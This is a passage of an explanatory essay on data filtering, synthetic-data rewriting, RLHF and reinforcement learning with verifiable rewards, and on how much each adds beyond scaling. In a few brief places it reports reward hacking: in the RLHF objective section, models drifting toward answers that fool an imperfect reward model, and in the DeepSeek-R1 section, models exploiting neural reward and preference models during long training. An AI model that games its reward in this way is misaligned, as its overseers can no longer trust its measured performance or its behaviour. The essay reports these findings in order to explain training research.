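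The implications are less clear for the many developers who train a fairly small model on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Patel and Han argue that these developers should filter less because they need so many tokens that they would otherwise have to repeat them. The 2025 paper found that the best filter loosens much more slowly when the model's size stays fixed and only the training gets longer. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger presumably depends on how much good text the developer has. Either way, filtering is a scale-dependent improvement whose benefit tends to fall with scale, so the gain of 12.0 may not hold for a frontier model.

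### Text written by models

Looser filters help only until developers run out of web text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a "data wall", where information-rich text becomes very scarce once corpora have grown to trillions of tokens. One response is to use synthetic data, by asking a model to rephrase existing documents, for example as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers, or to write new textbooks on given topics.

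Microsoft's phi models made the textbook approach famous from 2023. *BeyondWeb* reports that models with under 2 billion parameters, trained on a mix of synthetic and ordinary text, could outperform much larger ones. Microsoft later argued that synthetic text especially helps reasoning, but conceded that it may leave a model with weaker factual knowledge.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared synthetic textbooks and rephrased web text with ordinary web pages by training over 1,000 models, on up to 200 billion tokens each. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text. Training on textbooks alone gave clearly worse losses than training on web pages, and rephrased text alone was no better than web pages. Mixtures did much better. On the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached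 the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

That speed-up is relative to unfiltered Common Crawl, so ordinary filtering might also have produced some of it. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to write the synthetic text.

### The teacher's compute

Training on another model's output is a form of distillation. In the original version, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that actually came next. Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute.

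The 3 per cent covers only the student, not the compute used to train the teacher and run it to produce the probabilities. Epoch AI points out that regulatory thresholds usually leave this compute out, and its own estimates of training compute leave out the generation of synthetic data. Generating phi-4's synthetic text took about 25 per cent as much compute as pretraining the model, not counting the compute used to train GPT-4o, which wrote the text.

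Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, do charge for the writing. Suppose the student has N parameters and trains on D tokens, a fraction R of them rewritten by a model with Nᵣ parameters. Reading the original costs the rewriter about 2Nᵣ operations per token, and producing the new version costs another 2Nᵣ. The total is

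C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

If the student and rewriter are the same size and all the text is rewritten, total compute rises from 6ND to 10ND. A small rewriter adds little. In the team's largest experiment, a 22-billion-parameter student trained on data that was 32 per cent rewritten text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, which added less than 2 per cent to the compute.

That student used 10²² operations in all and beat its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections of text. Its average loss was 0.983 bits per byte, a measure that doesn't depend on how one splits text into tokens, against 1.061 for a model with the same compute and no rewritten text. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, or roughly eleven times the student's total. This is reasonable for a developer who downloads the rewriter for free. Including it brings the compute required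 for the result to about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or less per student if many students use the same rewriter.

On mathematics and code especially, the benefit of rewriting looks like knowledge passed from the rewriter to the student. The best share of rewritten text rose to 100 per cent for these subjects, and the rewriter had trained on better mathematics and code than the student's corpus contained.

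### Stretching a finite corpus

A developer building the strongest model has no stronger model to distill from, so the important question is whether a model can learn more from text it already has. Roberts and colleagues tested this using only 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They trained a rewriter on that text alone, apart from brief training in rewriting on 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites.

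Models trained only on the original text began to get worse after about three passes. At every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a mixture of original and rewritten text reached a lower loss than the best run on the originals alone. The best share of rewrites grew with the training budget, from 13 to 71 per cent for the largest model. Since the rewriter had little information that was not in the corpus, most of the gain presumably came from training on the same information in varied forms, which lets training go on longer before the model starts to memorise. On question-answering, however, the original text alone remained best up to a budget of about six passes.

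In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of real text and up to 32 rephrasings of each document, generated by an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding rephrasings lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, where it appeared to level off. By their figures for document length, the rephrasings came to about 3.7 billion tokens, more than 18 times the original corpus, but the improvement was only what they would expect from 1.48 times as much real text.

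Arranging the synthetic text better increased the maximum benefit. When the team joined all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", the benefit rose to the equivalent of having 1.64 times as much real text. When they instead inserted generated explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next, it rose to 1.80 times. The generator was much stronger than the student, so some of the gain may again come from distillation, although the team expects the methods to work without a stronger model.

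Developers can also get more from a fixed corpus with methods simpler than synthetic text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, combined repeated passes, stronger safeguards against memorisation, larger models, and ensembles, in which several models pool their predictions. It estimated that this combination could match its baseline with 5.17 times less text. That figure is only loosely comparable with 1.48 or 1.80, because the 2026 baseline already used some of those methods. The 2026 paper did find, however, that rephrasing adds to the benefit of ensembles. On present evidence, a developer with plenty of compute can make a fixed corpus as useful as one several times its size, but it is much less clear that anyone could make it as useful as one a hundred times its size.

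### Is choosing data a kind of scaling?

Filtering training data does not count as "just scaling" on the narrow reading. Patel and Han's gain of 12.0 came from changing the selection of text while compute stayed fixed, and filtering leaves a developer with less text to train on.

Under the intermediate reading, a gain counts as scaling if it comes from an input that money can buy and a curve predicts the return. Filtering fits this poorly because tightening a filter improves results at first and then worsens them, and the best setting changes as the model grows. Rewriting fits better because it uses compute and its returns have so far been predictable. Roberts and colleagues fitted their law to small runs and forecast the loss of a run with 33 times the compute to within 1.1 per cent. However, the apparent levelling-off at 32 rephrasings suggests that such a curve may not continue for long.

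Amodei's broad reading includes data quality, so it can cover all of this. There is a decent case for that, since a single classifier can sort trillions of tokens, nobody has to write rules about chemistry or law, and developers choose between corpora largely by running small tests. This is quite unlike designing a reasoning module by hand. But a person still decides what the classifier should look for. "Educational" is a broad target, and a model trained on educational pages may improve at many things nobody tested. Selecting pages because they resemble a benchmark is more like cramming for an exam, and Millidge suspects that a lot of recent data work does this.

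If Mohri's team is right that unfiltered text gives better results with enough compute, scaling alone could probably have replaced much of the filtering, at least for reducing loss. Filtering would then be mainly a way to save compute, and a very valuable one, since the alternative might take thousands of times more compute than any developer can now use. Those savings are limited, because developers can improve their selection from a fixed body of text only so far, and Patel and Han note that most of the corpora they tested are selections from the same Common Crawl. Distillation is different because much of what the student model gains comes from scaling that someone else has already done.

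## Instruction tuning and RLHF: new ability or ability already there

In instruction tuning and RLHF, unlike distillation, the new information comes largely from people, and there is little of it. OpenAI used about 40 contractors and some tens of thousands of prompts to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. That seems far too little to teach a network French or programming, so many researchers concluded that the base model already had these abilities and that post-training only brought them out. If they are right, much of what AI assistants can do comes from scale. But people mean at least three different things by "already there", and the evidence for each is different.

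### Demonstrations, preferences and a penalty

The best-known version of the recipe is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The model's loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but raters preferred models trained for longer.

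Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single score, r(x, y). For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

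loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a rater would prefer y₁. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 for y₁ gives 88 per cent. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other.

In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters to maximise

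E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

Here π is the model in training, π(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the demonstration stage. E stands for an average, first over prompts and the model's own answers, then over passages z of pretraining text. The objective has three terms:

- The reward, r(x, y), favours answers that the raters would probably like.
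- The penalty, weighted by β, discourages drift from the starting model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β. Without it, the model could drift towards odd answers that happen to fool the reward model, which is only an imperfect substitute for the raters.
- The pretraining term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The team added it because RLHF had lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation, a side effect they called an "alignment tax". Increasing β did not fully solve the problem, and the pretraining term worked better.

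Without the pretraining term, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. RLHF therefore reweights answers that the starting model could in principle have given. Because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, reweighting could make almost any answer likely, but large changes require large differences in reward. An answer that starts out a billion times less likely than the usual one needs a reward about 21β higher to become equally likely.

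*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly says that post-training elicits an ability if it makes already accessible behaviour more reliable, and creates one if it makes new behaviour accessible. It warns against assuming that supervised training always elicits abilities and reinforcement learning always creates them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that whether an ability is new may depend on which component skills the base model already has, a question that matters most for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

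### A small model that raters preferred to a large one

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. Raters chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time over GPT-3 without those examples, and 71 per cent of the time over GPT-3 with them.

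The comparison measures which answers contractors preferred on the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent. About 57 per cent of these requests asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Most of the test prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result was much the same on prompts written for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. The raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the result reflects a fair amount of personal taste.

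GPT-3 often failed by not attempting the task at all, so the result does not show that the small InstructGPT knew more or could reason better. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story prompts. The large InstructGPT wrote the story, although over 96 per cent of its fine-tuning data was in English. It also explained, not quite correctly, what a list in a piece of code was for, a question that GPT-3 answered about half the time. The model seems to have learned a general habit of doing what the prompt asks, and in both cases to have applied it to knowledge from pretraining.

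RLHF on the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that it improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. Converting this into a compute-equivalent gain of 100 would be a mistake, because that assumes a large enough GPT-3 would eventually catch up, and the paper started from the premise that larger models are not inherently better at following a user's intent.

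### Three meanings of "already there"

In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company suggested that its procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to get by prompting. Its reason was that the procedure used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining. That makes it unlikely that the model learned French in post-training, but 2 per cent of a very large budget could still teach a narrow skill. The claim is easier to test if one separates three senses in which a base model might already have an ability:

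- Some prompt brings it out, with no change to the parameters.
- A little further training brings it out.
- The network represents the relevant information internally, but the model cannot use it in its answers.

Multiple-choice exams are a good test of prompting because the base model only has to pick a letter. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that RLHF barely changed the average score across a set of such exams, which was 73.7 per cent for the GPT-4 base model and 74.0 per cent after RLHF. Scores on individual exams changed more. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4 to 86.2. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers, where following instructions is part of the task.

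In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave base models a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, which contained general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polite assistant. OpenAI models rated the answers to 1,000 requests that the researchers had collected. With the prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version. The prompt raised the base version of Llama-2-7B from 2.90 to 4.33, slightly below the 4.47 of its RLHF version.

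They also took answers written by a tuned Llama 2 model and checked which token the base model ranked first at each position. It matched the tuned model's token 77.7 per cent of the time. Most of the large differences were in words of style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot". This is decent evidence that the facts came from pretraining, but the percentage understates the effect of tuning. The base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had begun, and a single "cannot" near the start can decide whether the user gets an answer.

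How well prompting worked depended on the model and the test. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, which scores a first answer and a reply to a follow-up question out of 10. The GPT-4 base model averaged 6.50 with the prompt, and the tuned GPT-4 averaged 8.99. Most of the gap came from the follow-up, where the scores were 5.04 and 9.03. The prompt contained no follow-up questions. Adding two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official tuned model's 7.73. Adding more single-answer examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

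Part of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. When Zhao and colleagues made a base Mistral model always choose its most likely token, it scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL's prompt. Tuned models did about equally well under all the settings tested. Prompting therefore brings out a good deal of conversational ability, but less reliably than tuning. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

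### How much training is "a little"?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from web forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 of the rest themselves.

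Across 300 test prompts, raters found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. In tests with a smaller model, training on more varied prompts and better answers improved the output, as graded by ChatGPT, but making the training set up to 16 times larger did not. Adding only 30 example conversations to LIMA's training data raised its share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45 to 76 per cent. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model to converse from scratch.

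Raters' preferences, however, are a poor test of whether a model can do mathematics. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7 per cent right and the GSM8K-trained copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K-trained copy 0.24 per cent of the time. A judge like this would probably miss most of the improvement from better training.

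The team then varied the number of examples, up to 10,000 where a dataset had that many. Accuracy in mathematics, coding and multi-step question-answering kept rising roughly as a power law. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. This contradicts the idea that post-training teaches only style. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a little training is enough, since 1,000 examples is still very little. Larger models also gained more from the same examples, as expected if tuning builds on what pretraining supplied. But models could also learn something new from tuning, about news events that happened after their pretraining data ended.

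Others accept that the abilities are latent but deny that they are easy to extract. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, and post-training to the aerodynamic improvements a team can make during the season. His team raised one small model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48, mainly by changing the post-training. He calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because post-training can change how a model reasons as well as how it sounds. He estimates that excellent instruction tuning in industry typically uses about a million prompts, a thousand times as many as LIMA used.

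### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Much of this dispute is about quantities that the hypothesis never specified. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a way to state it precisely. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches δ, and they also define it for programs that have access to a model's parameters θ:

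C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when given θ

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra parameters, so evidence from prompting and from light training can be compared by program length. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit.

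The study used a version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from before midtraining, so the model had not yet been trained on that stage's instructions. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised its GSM8K score to 72.2 per cent. Without adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. The ability depends on pretraining. The study's best score with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1 per cent when starting from random parameters and 67.6 per cent when starting from pretrained ones.

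Reaching a model's best score can take much more information. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored at most 58.4 per cent on GSM8K, using a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' post-training, the best score was 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasise how much shorter the program became, but the 24-point gain matters too. It may mean that post-training added ability, or only that the team failed to find the best program for the pretrained model. The developers had also included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which probably helped.

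Including δ in the new definition resolves Raghavendra's objection, because a task can need little information for a good score and far more for an excellent one. The new definition also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, to count as superficial. They also count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, and even a short program can be hard to find.

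### Knowledge that never comes out

A model can also hold information that neither prompting nor ordinary post-training has made usable. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. It ranked the answers better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40 per cent. The improvement ranged from 14 per cent for the Llama model to 57 per cent for Gemma.

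In 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list themselves. All three models had already been through instruction tuning, so post-training had not enabled them to produce everything they could recognise. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, for people too, and a user who needs the author's name gets no benefit from a model that can only recognise it. The result is good evidence of hidden information, but it would be an overstatement to call that information an ability the model already has.

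### Credit for the ability and credit for the product

Under the narrow reading of "just scaling", which holds the recipe fixed, scaling can fairly be credited with most of the abilities that a prompt or a few hundred bytes can bring out, since the same methods get almost nothing from an untrained network. Scaling in this sense does not explain the assistant that people use, because somebody also had to think of collecting demonstrations, training a model of people's preferences and penalising drift. Raters preferred a model trained with those steps to one trained without them that had more than 100 times as many parameters.

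The evidence is mixed for the intermediate reading, which counts any input with predictable returns as scaling. Raghavendra's curves suggest that a developer can raise accuracy by adding worked examples, at least up to several thousand. In LIMA, however, general helpfulness did not improve with more examples, and the type of data seemed to matter more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues had similarly found that raters slightly preferred the outputs of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 13,000 prompts with contractors' demonstrations to those of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks.

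A defender of the narrow reading could reply that larger base models will need less tuning, until a short prompt is enough. Lin and colleagues' results suggested this, because their prompt beat official tuning only on the stronger base models. Zhao and colleagues later found the opposite trend, with tuning beating the prompt by 0.09 points for Llama-2-70B, 2.34 for Llama-3-70B and 2.49 for GPT-4. Developers had probably become better at post-training in the meantime, so the trend does not isolate the effect of a stronger base model, but it gives no sign that scale was making post-training unnecessary.

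## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

RLHF depends on people's judgement of answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead uses a program, which can check millions of answers at little cost. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems, so researchers disagree about whether it learns anything new from its own attempts or only gets better at using what it learned in pretraining.

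### The training loop

Most published recipes use some version of an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
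3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group and calculates a number called the advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A safeguard called clipping limits how far one update can move a token's probability.

The advantage of an answer is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

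Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it also reinforces any mistaken steps in a solution that reached the correct answer.

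### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but published few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek then described a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In its first experiment, R1-Zero, the company applied GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without instruction tuning. It prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer, with one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because a model in a long training run tends to exploit their mistakes.

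R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length, so some of the gain comes from extra inference compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the training at 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute.

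R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then ran GRPO with an extra reward for staying in one language, although this reward made performance slightly worse. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model again, on selected answers to reasoning problems and on other material such as writing. The last stage combined checkable tasks with rewards from preference models, which DeepSeek used only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led the model to exploit them.

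DeepSeek thought R1-Zero had developed new ways of reasoning by itself, such as checking its work and trying alternatives. It highlighted an "aha moment", when an intermediate version broke off a derivation with "Wait, wait" and started again. Others have since found this kind of reflection in base models, so it is weaker evidence of a new ability than it first appeared.

### One attempt or 256

Researchers often study this question with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

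A base model might have a 2 per cent chance of solving each of the two problems on a test. Its pass@1 is then 2 per cent, and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent. If training raises the chance on one problem to 60 per cent and lowers the chance on the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 30 per cent but pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. The base model has the higher pass rate from 35 attempts onward.

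Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. Distillation from R1, by contrast, improved a small model's results at every number of attempts.

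Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but do not help it reach new ones. They supported this by showing that a base model gave fairly high probability to its trained version's answers, though they checked only two problems. The range of solutions narrows because a model's probabilities must add up to one, so reinforcing some solutions takes probability from others. This may not matter much to users, since someone who cannot tell which of 256 answers is right would rather have a single answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right than one with a 2 per cent chance.

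### Lucky guesses and longer training

Pass@k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability if its correct answers are guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the correct answer 64 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the chain of thought to be correct. It concludes that the training does encourage correct reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

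Yue's team anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for the hardest problems. Of the 25 very hard GSM8K questions the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The coding results are more convincing, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it can't explain all the crossings.

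Another reply was that the training had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 method from Mingjie Liu and others, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the longer training gave the model solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and let it match larger models on some benchmarks. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, so the two findings are compatible.

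### When reinforcement learning widens a model's reach

Experiments in 2026 settled part of the dispute by showing that both outcomes occur. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts per problem on a range of tests. The most common result matched Yue's, with better pass@1 and worse pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark.

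The team also used a language model to sort Qwen's solutions by strategy. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. On one coding question, every base answer compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a much faster method. This suggests that training can produce new strategies, but the sample is small. A strategy that the base model uses 2 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that reweighting existing strategies can broaden coverage at a given number of attempts without creating new strategies.

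The effects of reinforcement learning are easier to examine in chess, where researchers can calculate the probability that a model gives to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, the reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move. A model that gives a correct move a 4 per cent chance will sometimes play it, but it would complete a solution that needs three such moves only about once in 16,000 attempts. Making each of those moves likely therefore produces a solution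 that the model would almost never have found before.

*Primitives and Paths* puts this in more general terms. If a model can already produce full solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has mastered the component skills but never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination. The essay cites an experiment by Yuan and others in which models that had learned two functions separately then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other. If the component skills are missing, other training has to supply them first. In the essay's own tests on three small models, some knew every component but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of combining the skills fixed this.

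This follows from the advantage formula, under which a group of attempts that all fail gives no training signal. If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 28 per cent chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is 0.16 per cent, so nearly every group contains only failures. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this limit in five models. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it had failed to solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those 20, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, but fell by 0.5 points with GRPO alone.

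The effect of GRPO alone varied widely around that average. GRPO raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on a set of 500 MATH problems from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent. The extra gain from Cai's method also comes partly from distillation, since the teacher provided ideas that the model had not found. Still, 20 solutions a round is very little teaching, and it seems to have made many other problems learnable.

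### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards are meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the same 500 MATH problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a newer test.

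Random rewards push an answer up about as often as down, so one would expect them to cancel out. Researchers have offered several explanations for the improvement:

- Clipping may not treat the two directions equally, and so may strengthen what the model already tends to do. In Qwen's case this includes a useful habit of reasoning in code.
- Qwen may have seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the set, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards switch the model towards retrieving these stored answers.
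- Strong models may benefit more generally. Some researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and have found gains outside the Qwen family.

A reported gain also depends on the starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, so part of a gain may be recovery from a bad format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem to prompts made of random tokens sharply changed the results. The instruction apparently draws out useful behaviour, which even random rewards can then reinforce.

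It is still unclear which explanation accounts for most of the effect. Whichever it is, a Qwen model's improvement on an old mathematics test is poor evidence that the model has learned to reason, and much of the research on this question uses Qwen models. Memorisation could also bias Yue's comparison by making the base model seem able to solve a wider range of problems than it can. Memorisation is less likely to explain the crossings on coding problems from August 2024 to January 2025, because most of those problems were too recent for the models to have seen.

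### A curve with a ceiling

Whatever reinforcement learning adds, developers want to know how much more they would get by paying for more of it. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 processor-hours to find out. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved as training went on, and fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, C the compute used so far, and A the ceiling that the score approaches (this A is not the advantage). C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A model that starts at 20 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent and B equal to 1, scores 40 per cent at C_mid, 52 per cent with four times as much compute, and 57.6 per cent with sixteen times as much.

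The team fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000. They preferred it to a power law because the fits were more stable. Kaplan's power law for pretraining loss had shown no flattening in the range measured, but under the S-shaped curve, adding compute beyond a certain point barely improves performance.

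That contrast can mislead, because the 2020 law for compute applies when the model and its training text grow along with compute. Khatri's curve describes one model making repeated passes over the same set of about 53,000 problems, and gains from pretraining also flatten when the model and text are fixed. A larger model had a higher ceiling and beat the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. In Shen's chess experiments, pretraining loss was similarly a very good predictor of the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, and the same patterns appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

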